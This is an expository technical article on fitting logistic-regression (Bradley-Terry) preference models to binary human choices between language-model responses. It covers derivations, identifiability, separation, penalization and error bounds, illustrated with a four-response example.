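# Ranking responses with a logistic-regression preference model: error bounds and algorithms for learning from binary human choices

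## Background: from a choice between two responses to a ranking

A preference model estimates how desirable each of several things is from a record of choices between pairs of them. Statisticians have built such models for chess players, wines, universities and academic journals, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists many other uses. AI developers now build them for the output of language models. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. After many such picks, the developer fits a model that can score any response, including responses that no person has read. Comparisons are popular because people often find them easier than grading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that this was true in some of the tasks tested, and that comparisons were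 just as useful for learning what people wanted.

The plainest model of this kind that can score new responses is a logistic regression. It describes each response to a prompt by d numbers, the feature vector φ, and it has one unknown weight for each feature. The vector of weights is θ. A response's score is the weighted sum of its features, θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + … + θ_dφ_d, and a higher score means a more preferred response. The procedure has three steps:

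1. Collect n choices between pairs of responses.
2. Find the weights θ̂ under which those choices are most probable.
3. Compute θ̂·φ for each of the m responses to be ranked, and sort.

The running example is a prompt with four responses, each described by two features, accuracy and brevity: A = (2, 1), B = (1, 2), C = (0, 1) and D = (1, 0). The true weights are θ* = (1, 0.5), so a point of accuracy counts twice as much as a point of brevity. The scores are 2.5 for A, 2.0 for B, 1.0 for D and 0.5 for C, so the true order is A, B, D, C. In practice, nobody knows θ* or the scores, and the only data are people's choices between responses.

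### The choice model

People do not always pick the response with the higher score. They misread, they waver, and they differ from one another. The model therefore gives a probability for each choice. Let z be the feature difference, the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second. Then

P(first chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ·z)).

The quantity θ·z is just the difference between the two scores. When it is zero, the choice is a coin flip. A difference of 1 gives the better response a probability of 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Put in odds, each extra unit of score difference multiplies the odds of being chosen by e, about 2.72. Here are all six pairs of the example, with the better response first:

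| Pair | Feature difference z | Score difference | P(first chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| D and C | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| B and D | (0, 2) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| A and D | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| B and C | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| A and C | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.88 |

A and B have the same feature difference as D and C. In both pairs, the choice is whether one more point of accuracy is worth one less point of brevity. The model depends on the responses only through z, so a choice in either pair gives the same information about θ. A developer could therefore learn how A and B compare by showing people only D and C. A and C differ only in accuracy, and B and D differ only in brevity.

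Logistic regression is the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It models the logarithm of the odds of a "yes" as a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant, the intercept. The choice model is a logistic regression whose inputs are the entries of z and whose "yes" means that the person chose the first response. AI developers call models that score responses "reward models", and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes their training as logistic regression on reward differences.

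The model has no intercept, because the order in which the two responses are listed should not affect the probability of choosing either one. Swapping them turns z into −z, so the probabilities of choosing the first-listed response before and after the swap must add up to one. With an intercept b, these would be 1/(1 + exp(−b − θ·z)) and 1/(1 + exp(−b + θ·z)), which add up to one only if b = 0. A nonzero b would represent a preference for whichever response comes first on the screen, like home advantage in sport. An intercept can also ruin the fit in practice. Many datasets store each pair as "chosen" and "rejected", and an analyst who always subtracts the rejected response from the chosen one gets a "yes" in every row. Software that adds an intercept by default can then fit the data perfectly by making the intercept enormous, which leaves the weights meaningless.

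### Where the formula comes from

The logistic curve follows from a simple account of how people choose, which economists call a random utility model. Suppose a reader forms an impression of each response, equal to the response's score (s₁ or s₂) plus a random error, and picks the response that left the better impression. The derivation assumes that the errors are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve under which a draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

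Hold the first impression at some value x. Its probability density there is exp(s₁ − x)·exp(−exp(s₁ − x)). The second impression falls below x, so that the first response wins, with probability exp(−exp(s₂ − x)). The product of the two is

exp(s₁)·exp(−x)·exp(−[exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)]·exp(−x)).

It remains to integrate over every value x could take. Substituting u = exp(−x) turns the expression into an ordinary exponential integral, and the result is

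P(first chosen) = exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))).

Since s₁ − s₂ = θ·z, this is the model above. There is also a shorter derivation, because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables of the same scale follows a logistic distribution, a property listed in course notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical university. At scale 1, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8. The gap of 0.5 between A and B is just over a quarter of that, which is why readers choose B so often.

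Hamilton and colleagues trace one reason for assuming Gumbel errors, rather than the more familiar normal ones, to a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its error tends towards a normal distribution. If the strongest stimulus alone determines the impression, the error tends, for many kinds of stimuli, towards a Gumbel distribution. People probably don't judge written responses in exactly either way. Impressions with exponential distributions also lead to the same formula, and normal errors lead to the Thurstone-Mosteller model, whose fitted results are usually very similar. The case for the logistic model rests largely on convenience, since it gives a closed formula and lets analysts use the standard tools of logistic regression.

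The derivation shows that choices do not determine the zero point of the scores, since adding 10 to both s₁ and s₂ leaves every probability unchanged. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, no unique set of scores best fits a record of choices until the score of a reference response is fixed. Similarly, in the version with features, any feature that has the same value for both responses, such as the length of the prompt, contributes zero to z, so its weight never enters the likelihood. Scores from such data therefore support comparisons only between responses to the same prompt. A score of 2.5 on one prompt and 2.0 on another does not establish that people like the first response more.

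The other is the size of the noise. Suppose the errors have scale τ instead of 1. The same derivation gives

P(first chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ·z/τ)),

in which only the ratio θ/τ appears. Doubling all the weights and doubling the noise changes nothing that anyone could observe. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, accordingly sets the scale to 1 by convention and warns that it does not thereby cease to exist. In the example, weights of (2, 1) with τ = 2 yield exactly the table above. Weights of (2, 1) with τ = 1 describe more consistent readers, who choose A over B 73% of the time instead of 62%. The order of the four responses is the same in both cases, because multiplying all scores by a positive number never reorders them. A long weight vector may therefore mean strong preferences or careful readers, and the choices cannot tell the two apart. At the extremes, as Li and Xu (2026),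 in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, note, very large noise pushes every probability to one half and makes the answers useless, while vanishing noise makes every choice certain.

Real choices are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that the people who labeled its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If two people independently choose the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 72.6% agreement implies that p is about 0.84. That corresponds to a score difference of about 1.6, close to the one between A and D. The conversion is rough because it treats all pairs as equally hard, but it suggests that people usually, though not always, choose the better response in a typical pair.

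### One score per item, or one weight per feature

The classical form of the model, known as the Bradley-Terry model, has no features. Each of the m items has its own free score, and the analyst estimates all m scores at once. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that this is also a logistic regression, with one feature per item. Feature i is 1 for item i and 0 for every other item, so each difference vector has one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere.

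The classical form suits a fixed list of contestants that meet repeatedly. Public rankings of language models use it. The items are the models, and each comparison records which of two models gave the answer a person preferred. The form does not suit ranking responses, because a language model seldom writes the same response twice. Nearly every response that needs a score is therefore new, and a new item has no score until somebody compares it with another.

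Features let the model score a response that nobody has compared with any other. If a fifth response E = (1, 1) joins the example without any comparisons, its score under θ* is 1.5, which ranks it between B and D. Fang and colleagues identify this as the purpose of a shared scoring function in language-model training, where it predicts preferences for prompt-response pairs that are absent from the data.

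Using either model means giving up some flexibility. A table of choice probabilities for four responses contains six free numbers, one for each pair. The classical model has three (four scores, less the arbitrary zero point), and the model with two features has only two. The odds of A over B are 1.65 to 1 and the odds of B over D are 2.72 to 1, so both models force the odds of A over D to be the product, 4.48 to 1, whatever people choose when they see A beside D. The version with features also assigns even odds to two responses with identical features, however much readers prefer one of them. Statisticians also use a compromise that gives each item a weighted sum of features plus a leftover score of its own. Li and Xu include it among their examples, with constraints that stop the two parts from standing in for each other. Like the classical model, it has difficulty with new items, because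 their leftover scores are unknown.

### Fitting and sorting

In the second step of the procedure, zᵢ denotes the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one in comparison i. If the answers are independent, the probability of all n answers is the product of the terms 1/(1 + exp(−θ·zᵢ)). The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the weight vector that maximizes this product or, equivalently, minimizes the sum of log(1 + exp(−θ·zᵢ)).

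Suppose three readers choose A over B, A over C, and B over D. Under the weights (1, 0.5) the record has probability 0.62 × 0.88 × 0.73, or about 0.40. Under the reversed weights (0.5, 1), which put brevity first, it has probability 0.38 × 0.73 × 0.88, or about 0.24. The record favours the first set of weights, and the whole difference comes from the choice of A over B, the one pair of the three where the two features pull against each other; the other two probabilities merely trade places. (Three choices this consistent are in fact too few to fit: larger and larger weights keep raising the probability, a case called separation, to which the next section turns.)

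When a finite maximum exists, the fitted probabilities reproduce the feature totals in the data. The accuracy points of all the chosen responses add up to exactly the total that the fitted model predicts for those pairs, and so do the brevity points. Hamilton and colleagues describe the same property for the classical model, where each contestant's expected number of wins equals its actual number of wins.

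The third step needs no statistics, and it can give the right order despite some errors in the second. For example, an estimate of (0.9, 0.7) gets both weights wrong, but the resulting scores for A, B, C and D are 2.5, 2.3, 0.7 and 0.9, which still rank the responses correctly.

### From chess to reward models

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the classical model in the late 1920s as a way to rate chess players in tournaments where not every player meets every other. His work attracted little notice, and the model is now named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. At about the same time as Zermelo, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people compare two stimuli by comparing their impressions of them, which contain normally distributed errors.

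In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice. The axiom requires that the relative chances of two options stay the same when other options join or leave the menu. If a reader who sees all four responses of the example picks A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.31, then a reader who sees only A and B must pick A with probability 0.51/(0.51 + 0.31), which is the 0.62 of the table. Luce showed that choices obey the axiom exactly when each option has a positive strength and wins in proportion to it. (The same idea underlies the Plackett-Luce model, which covers rankings of several responses at once.)

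The economist Daniel McFadden introduced features in a 1974 paper on the conditional logit model, which made the worth of an option depend on its known characteristics, such as travel time and cost for a commuter choosing between car and bus. McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that the model drew on the work of Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. According to the Nobel Prize website (2018), psychologists had treated choice itself as random, whereas McFadden assumed that each person chooses deterministically and attributed the randomness to what the analyst cannot observe, including differences in taste between people. Both interpretations apply to data from a team of labelers, because some of the noise comes from individual labelers' inconsistency and some from disagreement within the team. A single θ describes the team's shared taste, and the error term covers the rest.

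Computer scientists took up the model to teach machines tasks whose goals are hard to write down. Early versions used scores that were linear in hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced the linear scores with a neural network fitted to people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They then used the network's output as the reward for training agents in Atari games and simulated robotics.

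InstructGPT brought the method to language models in three stages. The developers first trained a language model on human-written demonstrations. They then fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, using 33,000 prompts. The fit does not determine the zero point of the scores, so they shifted the scores to make the human demonstrations average zero. Finally, they trained the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Zeng and colleagues still present these stages as the standard pipeline in October 2026. The logistic fit is part of the second stage, and any error in it carries into the third.

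A reward model of this type uses the same formula as the example in its final step. The network turns the prompt and response into a vector of d numbers at its last layer, then multiplies that vector by a column of d weights to get the score (*Probing Preference Representations*, 2025). The vector is φ and the column is θ. The example has two features, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that *reward-lens* (2026) examines, has 4,096, none of which has a label such as "accuracy".

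The correspondence is exact only if φ is fixed while θ is fitted. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume this in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, whose error bounds are a starting point for much later theory. They take φ to be a language model without its last layer, and they acknowledge that InstructGPT trained the features along with the weights. Some recent systems come closer to the assumption. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) first adapts a language model to pairwise choices, then freezes it and uses it to extract features. Five linear functions of these features score separate aspects of a response, and one pass through the network yields a total score for ranking. Some systems still use features that a person can read. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds response length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to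 the prompt to a network's text representation, and its best version picks the response that people preferred in 83% of pairs.

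## When the choices determine the weights

A record of choices can fail to determine the weights for two reasons. The first is a failure of identifiability, where several weight vectors would fit equally well even with unlimited answers about the same pairs. The second occurs when the pairs are suitable but the answers are so one-sided that larger weights always fit better, so no finite estimate exists. Both problems may produce similar symptoms, such as a singular matrix or enormous standard errors. An analyst needs different pairs to fix the first problem, and more answers or an extra assumption to fix the second.

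### Which pairs can fix the weights

Suppose enough people judge each pair that the analyst knows every choice probability exactly. The logistic curve always rises, so each probability corresponds to a single value of θ·z. Each pair therefore gives one linear equation in the d weights. These equations have a single solution if and only if the feature differences z span all d dimensions, meaning that only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. If some nonzero v is perpendicular to them all, θ and θ + v predict the same probability for every pair in the data.

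Spanning d directions takes at least d different pairs of responses. A reward model with 4,096 features therefore needs at least 4,096 different pairs, since repeating a pair does not add a new direction.

The condition fails in the running example if people compare only A with B and D with C. Both feature differences are (1, −1), so the answers determine only that θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.5. The true weights (1, 0.5) satisfy this equation, but so do (3, 2.5) and (−1, −1.5). The first two weight vectors give the ranking A, B, D, C, and the third gives D, C, A, B. All three rankings have A above B and D above C, but they differ on whether A is above D, and more answers to the same two questions would not resolve this. If people instead compare A with C and B with D, the feature differences are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the answers determine each weight separately.

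Li and Xu state the condition in terms of a comparison graph, which has a point for each response and a line between any two that people compare. If the graph falls into K groups with no lines between them, the condition uses a table with one row per response, K columns that mark its group and d columns that hold its features. Without side constraints, the weights are identifiable exactly when this table has rank d + K, which means that no column is a linear combination of the others. With the groups {A, B} and {C, D}, the rank is 3 instead of 4, because accuracy and brevity add up to 3 for both A and B and to 1 for both C and D. Raising both weights by t raises the scores of A and B by 3t each and those of C and D by t each, which doesn't affect comparisons within either group.

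People's choices can determine the weights even when the comparison graph is in several pieces. Li and Xu give an example with four alternatives whose features are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), where people compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The feature differences for these two pairs span the plane, so the choices determine both weights. The plan of comparing A with C and B with D works the same way. Nobody compares A with B, even indirectly, but the answers still establish that A is better because the same two weights determine all four scores.

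This cannot happen when each item has its own free score, because adding a constant to the scores of A and C would leave every probability unchanged. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021), which studies free scores, therefore assumes a connected graph throughout. With features, a connected graph is not sufficient. If all the responses were equally brief, for example, the weight on brevity would not affect any comparison. Fang and colleagues explain that models combining free scores with features need conditions on both the graph and the features, because the free scores can absorb any feature of an item that stays the same across comparisons.

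Zhu and colleagues assume that the weights sum to zero in order to make them identifiable. This is harmless when each item has its own free score, because it only fixes the zero point. With general features, the assumption can exclude the true weights, as it does in the example, because no weight vector that rewards both accuracy and brevity sums to zero. The assumption is also unnecessary when the feature differences span all d directions.

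### The likelihood

Whether the answers give a finite estimate depends on the shape of the likelihood. With zᵢ as before (chosen minus rejected), let pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−θ·zᵢ)) be the probability that the model gives to the choice made in comparison i. The log-likelihood, its gradient (the vector of slopes) and its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) are

ℓ(θ) = −Σ log(1 + exp(−θ·zᵢ)),

∇ℓ(θ) = Σ (1 − pᵢ)zᵢ,

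∇²ℓ(θ) = −Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ.

Here zᵢzᵢᵀ is the d × d table of products of the entries of zᵢ. In the gradient, each choice pushes the weights in the direction of its own feature difference, and the push is stronger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. The Hessian does not depend on the answers, because reversing a choice swaps pᵢ with 1 − pᵢ and leaves zᵢzᵢᵀ unchanged. Minus the Hessian is therefore the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the choices determine the weights in each direction. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest, at 0.25, when both choices are equally likely. At the true weights it is 0.20 for B and D and 0.10 for A and C.

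The Hessian also shows that ℓ is concave, so any local maximum is a global maximum. If the feature differences span all d dimensions, ℓ has at most one maximum. It may have none, and Li and Xu stress that this can happen even when the Fisher information matrix is invertible.

Suppose five people compare A with C and another five compare B with D. If four choose A and three choose B, setting the gradient to zero gives 2θ₁ = log(4/1) and 2θ₂ = log(3/2), so the estimate is (0.69, 0.20). If all five choose A, the accuracy entry of the gradient is 10/(1 + exp(2θ₁)), which is positive at every finite weight:

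| Accuracy weight | Probability that all five choose A | Slope of the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.0005 |

The best accuracy weight is infinite, while the brevity weight stays at 0.20.

### Separation

In this design, a unanimous verdict on either pair is enough to prevent a finite estimate. Under the true weights, five readers agree about A and C with probability 0.53 and about B and D with probability 0.21. The chance that no finite estimate exists is therefore 1 − 0.47 × 0.79, or about 63%. With 25 answers on each pair it is about 4%. (The next section takes up how many choices are enough in general.)

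*An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* identifies two main causes of separation, strong effects and little information, and both apply here. Readers are more likely to be unanimous on the pair with the larger score difference. More consistent readers also make a finite estimate less likely. With weights of (2, 1), five answers on each pair fail to give one 96% of the time. The features that people care about most can therefore be the hardest to measure with a small dataset.

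The choices are separated if some direction v satisfies v·zᵢ ≥ 0 for every choice and v·zᵢ > 0 for at least one. Moving the weights along v never makes an observed choice less probable and makes at least one more probable, so no finite weights fit best. Separation is complete if some v makes v·zᵢ positive for every choice, and quasi-complete otherwise. The three choices of the previous section (A over B, A over C, B over D) are completely separated, since v = (2, 1) gives 1, 4 and 2. Five votes out of five for A and three out of five for B are quasi-completely separated.

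The opposite case is overlap, in which every direction that affects the likelihood lowers the probability of at least one observed choice. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, proved that logistic regression has a finite estimate exactly when the data overlap. Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, extend the result to rankings and many other kinds of response. To prove the harder half, that overlap guarantees a finite estimate, they show that there is a constant c > 0 such that any weight vector of length r in one of these directions gives some observed choice a value θ·zᵢ of −cr or less. That choice then has a probability of at most 1/(1 + exp(cr)). The whole likelihood can be no larger, so it tends to zero as r grows, and its maximum must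 lie at a finite distance.

Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, uses directions in weight space to describe both identifiability and the existence of a finite estimate. The likelihood is flat along a direction of constancy, so the weights are not identifiable. The likelihood never falls along a direction of recession, and a finite estimate exists exactly when every direction of recession is also a direction of constancy. The weights can be unidentifiable even when a finite estimate exists, and they can be identifiable when none does. For example, if people compare only A with B and D with C, and six answers out of ten favour the more accurate response, a line of finite weight vectors fits equally well, all with θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.41.

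For free scores, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits the corresponding criterion to a 1957 paper by Ford. For every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other, so the criterion fails if one item has lost all its comparisons.

### Testing for separation

With two features, an analyst can find v by drawing the feature differences. With hundreds, v may combine many features, none of which separates the choices by itself. The standard test is a linear program, which optimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints:

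maximize Σ v·zᵢ subject to v·zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

If the largest possible sum is zero, the data overlap. If any v gives a positive sum, doubling v doubles the sum, so the program has no upper limit and the data show separation. Overlap also comes with a certificate that anyone can check, namely multipliers uᵢ ≥ 1 for which Σ uᵢzᵢ = 0. Suppose a fourth reader prefers C to A, which adds (−2, 0) to the three choices above. Then

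2(1, −1) + 1(2, 0) + 1(0, 2) + 2(−2, 0) = (0, 0),

so this single dissent is enough to make the estimate finite.

*Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) reports that linear programs become hard to solve as the number of features grows. Geyer reports that older methods took more than three days on a problem with 1,024 cells and 781 parameters, while newer ones take 150 milliseconds, or 25 minutes with a proof in exact arithmetic. Sablica and colleagues add a shortcut that uses a subset of the data. If the subset overlaps and spans the same directions as the full data, the full data overlap too. Separation in the subset does not prove separation in the full data, because the remaining choices may contradict v.

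The usual output of a regression program is a poor substitute for the test. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted free scores to 262 basketball games, including 17 played by the Philadelphia 76ers, who lost them all. The software gave the 76ers a score of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845, and issued no warning. Taken at face value, these numbers provide no evidence of a difference between the 76ers and the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games. The reported values are also arbitrary because they depend on when the algorithm stops, as *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* points out.

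According to Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, Stata by default removes the features and observations involved in quasi-complete separation and fits the model to the rest. In the example, this would remove accuracy, the more important feature. Rusch and colleagues advise against dropping such features because they are highly predictive.

### Keeping the estimate finite

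The simplest remedy is to collect more answers. *Bring More Data!* finds in simulations that sampling until separation disappears performs adequately, but that it is inefficient compared with applying Firth's correction to the original data. That correction is one of three common ways to get a finite estimate from the choices at hand:

- **A bound on the weights.** Zhu and colleagues maximize the likelihood only over weight vectors of length at most R. This assumes that the analyst knows such a limit in advance. In the example, any R below 1.12 excludes the true weights.
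- **A ridge penalty.** The analyst maximizes ℓ(θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, note that this gives the most probable weights if, before seeing any choices, one takes them to be independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1/λ.
- **Firth's correction.** The analyst maximizes ℓ(θ) + ½ log det I(θ), where det I(θ) is the determinant of the Fisher information. Its original purpose was to reduce bias. Kosmidis and Firth prove that it always gives finite estimates if the feature differences span all d directions, because the determinant falls to zero as any weight grows without limit.

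In the example, Firth's correction amounts to adding half a vote to each side of each pair. A result of 5 to 0 becomes 5.5 to 0.5, which gives an accuracy weight of ½ log 11, or 1.20. The table compares the methods when all five readers choose A and three out of five choose B:

| Method | Accuracy weight (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite |
| Bound, R = 2 | 1.99 |
| Bound, R = 5 | 5.00 |
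| Ridge, λ = 1 | 1.06 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 1.96 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 2.92 |
| Firth's correction | 1.20 |

The ridge needs a value of λ, which analysts usually choose by testing predictions on choices left out of the fit. Varin and Firth derive a quicker rule and test it on simulated tournaments with 20 to 60 items. The ridge with this rule predicted better than Firth's correction, which mostly beat plain maximum likelihood. With 20 items and few comparisons, maximum likelihood did worse than a forecast that ignored the items. They drew the true strengths from the normal distribution that the ridge assumes, but the results changed little with heavier-tailed strengths. These simulations used free scores and normal errors, so they are only indirect evidence about feature weights.

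None of these methods corrects for a bad choice of pairs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSCAR* that when several parameter values give identical predictions, the ridge penalty alone decides among them. If people see only A beside B and D beside C, even unlimited answers and a very weak ridge lead to the weights (0.25, −0.25), the shortest vector whose entries have the right difference. Those weights penalize brevity and give A and D equal scores, although A's true score is 1.5 higher. Firth's correction has no solution in this case, because the determinant is zero for every θ.

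Li and Xu similarly object that, under separation, a finite estimate does not show that the choices were informative, and its size depends mainly on the strength of the penalty or bound. The table supports this for the bound and the ridge. The ½ that multiplies the penalty in Firth's correction is also a setting, although the correction looks more objective because it appears to have none. Replacing the ½ with 0.1 would raise the accuracy weight from 1.20 to 1.97. The data alone give only a lower limit on this weight. A weight below 0.10 would produce a 5 to 0 result less than 5% of the time, but no weight is too large to produce one.

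Confidence intervals around a corrected estimate can hide this. Kosmidis and Firth warn that when the true weights are large enough, the usual intervals never contain them. With five answers on A and C, no 95% interval from Firth's correction extends above about 2.8, so the interval would always miss a true accuracy weight of 3.

Geyer instead accepts the infinite weight and reports the fitted probabilities, which converge even though the weights do not. This avoids an arbitrary penalty, but the predictions for new pairs can be badly overconfident. With an infinite accuracy weight, the model predicts that A always beats B, but the true probability is 0.62.

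The effect on the ranking depends on which comparisons the infinite weights affect. When readers are unanimous only about A and C, every method in the table puts the four responses in the right order. There is an 11% chance that all ten readers pick the better response, in which case the choices contain no information about whether accuracy or brevity matters more. The bound, the ridge and Firth's correction then all give the two features equal weight, which leaves A and B tied. With the ridge, this tie depends on the units. If the analyst records brevity in half-points, which doubles every brevity value, the ridge with λ = 1 ranks B above A, while Firth's correction still gives a tie.

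## How far the fitted weights can be from the true ones

Even when the fitted weights are finite, a second group of people answering the same questions would produce different ones, and neither set would equal θ*.

Suppose 200 people compare A with C and another 200 compare B with D. Each comparison of A with C adds p(1 − p)z₁² = 0.105 × 4 = 0.42 to the Fisher information about the accuracy weight, so 200 of them add 84. When n is large, the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is roughly normal, with a variance equal to the inverse of the information. The standard error of the accuracy weight is then 1/√84, or about 0.11. For the brevity weight, the information is 200 × 0.197 × 4 = 157, and the standard error is about 0.08. In most such datasets, the estimated accuracy weight would fall between 0.79 and 1.21 and the estimated brevity weight between 0.34 and 0.66. The same number of answers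 gives a more precise estimate of the brevity weight because the scores of B and D are closer, and answers near an even split carry more information. Quadrupling the number of choices halves both standard errors.

This calculation relies on n being large. With five answers on each pair, the formula still gives standard errors of 0.69 and 0.50, even though 63% of such datasets have no finite estimate. Theorists have therefore looked for bounds that hold at a stated sample size.

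### An upper bound for weights of limited length

The bound of Zhu and colleagues applies to the estimate θ̂ that maximizes the likelihood over weight vectors of length at most R. Let W be the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the n comparisons, and for any vector v let ‖v‖_W = √(vᵀWv), which is the root-mean-square of v·zᵢ. The bound limits ‖Δ‖_W, where Δ = θ̂ − θ* is the error in the weights. ‖Δ‖_W is the root-mean-square error in the score differences of the pairs in the data, so any component of Δ orthogonal to every zᵢ does not affect it.

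With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{W+λI} ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λR²).

Here C is a numerical constant that they leave unspecified, I is the identity matrix, λ is any positive number, and γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the likelihood:

γ = 1/(2 + exp(2LR) + exp(−2LR)).

The proof compares the curvature of the log-likelihood with the slope that noise can give it at the true weights. We first take λ = 0, which is allowed when W is invertible, and write f(θ) = −ℓ(θ)/n for the average loss that the estimate minimizes.

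The curvature comes first. The Hessian of f is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ, and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) equals 1/(2 + exp(t) + exp(−t)) with t = θ·zᵢ. This factor shrinks as t moves away from zero in either direction. Feature vectors have length at most L, so their differences have length at most 2L, and t lies between −2LR and 2LR. The factor therefore never falls below γ for any permitted θ, which gives

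f(θ̂) − f(θ*) − ∇f(θ*)·Δ ≥ (γ/2)‖Δ‖_W².

The gradient at the true weights would be zero with unlimited data, so any nonzero value is noise. With each pair in the order people saw it, let eᵢ be the answer (1 if the person chose the first response, 0 otherwise) minus its true probability. Then −∇f(θ*) is the average of eᵢzᵢ, and each eᵢ has mean zero and variance at most 1/4. Let G be the size of the gradient on the scale that matches ‖·‖_W, so G² = ∇f(θ*)ᵀW⁻¹∇f(θ*). Because the answers are independent, the cross terms in G² average to zero, and the mean of G² is at most tr(W⁻¹W)/(4n) = d/(4n). This is how the number of features, d, enters the bound. A standard inequality for sums of bounded errors then shows that G² exceeds a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at most δ.

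To combine the two, note that f(θ̂) ≤ f(θ*), because θ̂ minimizes f. The curvature inequality then implies

(γ/2)‖Δ‖_W² ≤ −∇f(θ*)·Δ ≤ G‖Δ‖_W,

where the last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Dividing by ‖Δ‖_W leaves ‖Δ‖_W ≤ 2G/γ, and inserting the limit on G gives the result. The same steps yield a version without an unknown constant: averaged over datasets, ‖Δ‖_W² is at most d/(γ²n).

If W is not invertible, the proof uses W + λI in its place. This adds λ‖Δ‖² to the squared error, and the added term is at most 4λR² because both weight vectors have length at most R. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(R²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the root equal. This λ appears only in the measure of error and does not affect the fitted weights, unlike the ridge penalty in the previous section, which has the same symbol.

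The printed lemma has LR where the formula for γ above has 2LR. The proof establishes the bound only with 2LR, since two feature vectors of length L that point in opposite directions differ by a vector of length 2L. The paper's later theorem about splitting full rankings into pairs also has 2LR.

The correction matters because γ shrinks exponentially. The table shows how many choices would guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 0.5 in the score differences with two features, using the version of the bound that has no unknown constant.

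| L·R | Largest possible score difference | 1/γ | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 210 |
| 1 | 2 | 9.5 | 730 |
| 2 | 4 | 57 | 26,000 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 150 | 180,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 3.9 billion |

Once LR exceeds about 2, each increase of 1 in LR multiplies the required number of choices by about 55. Rescaling the features does not help, because halving every feature doubles every weight and leaves LR unchanged.

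### What the bound gives in the example

The longest feature vectors in the example, those of A and B, have length √5, or 2.24. The true weight vector has length 1.12. If R is set to exactly that length, LR is 2.5 and 1/γ is 150. With 400 choices, the bound on the root-mean-square error is √(2/400) × 150, or 10.6. The actual error implied by the standard errors of 0.11 and 0.08 is 0.19, which is 56 times smaller. The bound adds nothing to the assumption behind it, because two weight vectors of length 1.12 can be at most 3.2 apart on this scale. It would take about 4,500 choices to bring the bound below 3.2, and 1.2 million to bring it down to 0.19.

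Most of the gap comes from 2LR. The pairs in the data have feature differences of length 2, so no permitted weight vector gives them a score difference above 2.24, whereas the bound allows for 5. Using 2.24 in the formula for γ lowers the bound from 10.6 to 0.81. Much of the remaining gap arises because the proof combines the greatest possible noise with the least possible curvature. Both depend on p(1 − p), so a lopsided pair adds less curvature to the likelihood but also has less noisy answers. If the proof could use this, 1/γ would become 1/√γ, and the bound would be about 0.24.

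The bound is therefore useful mainly for showing how the squared error scales. The error grows in proportion to d and falls in inverse proportion to n, however the pairs were chosen. Zhu and colleagues note that a matching lower bound rules out a better dependence on either. The upper bound is far too pessimistic to use for deciding how many people to recruit.

### Directions that the data barely cover

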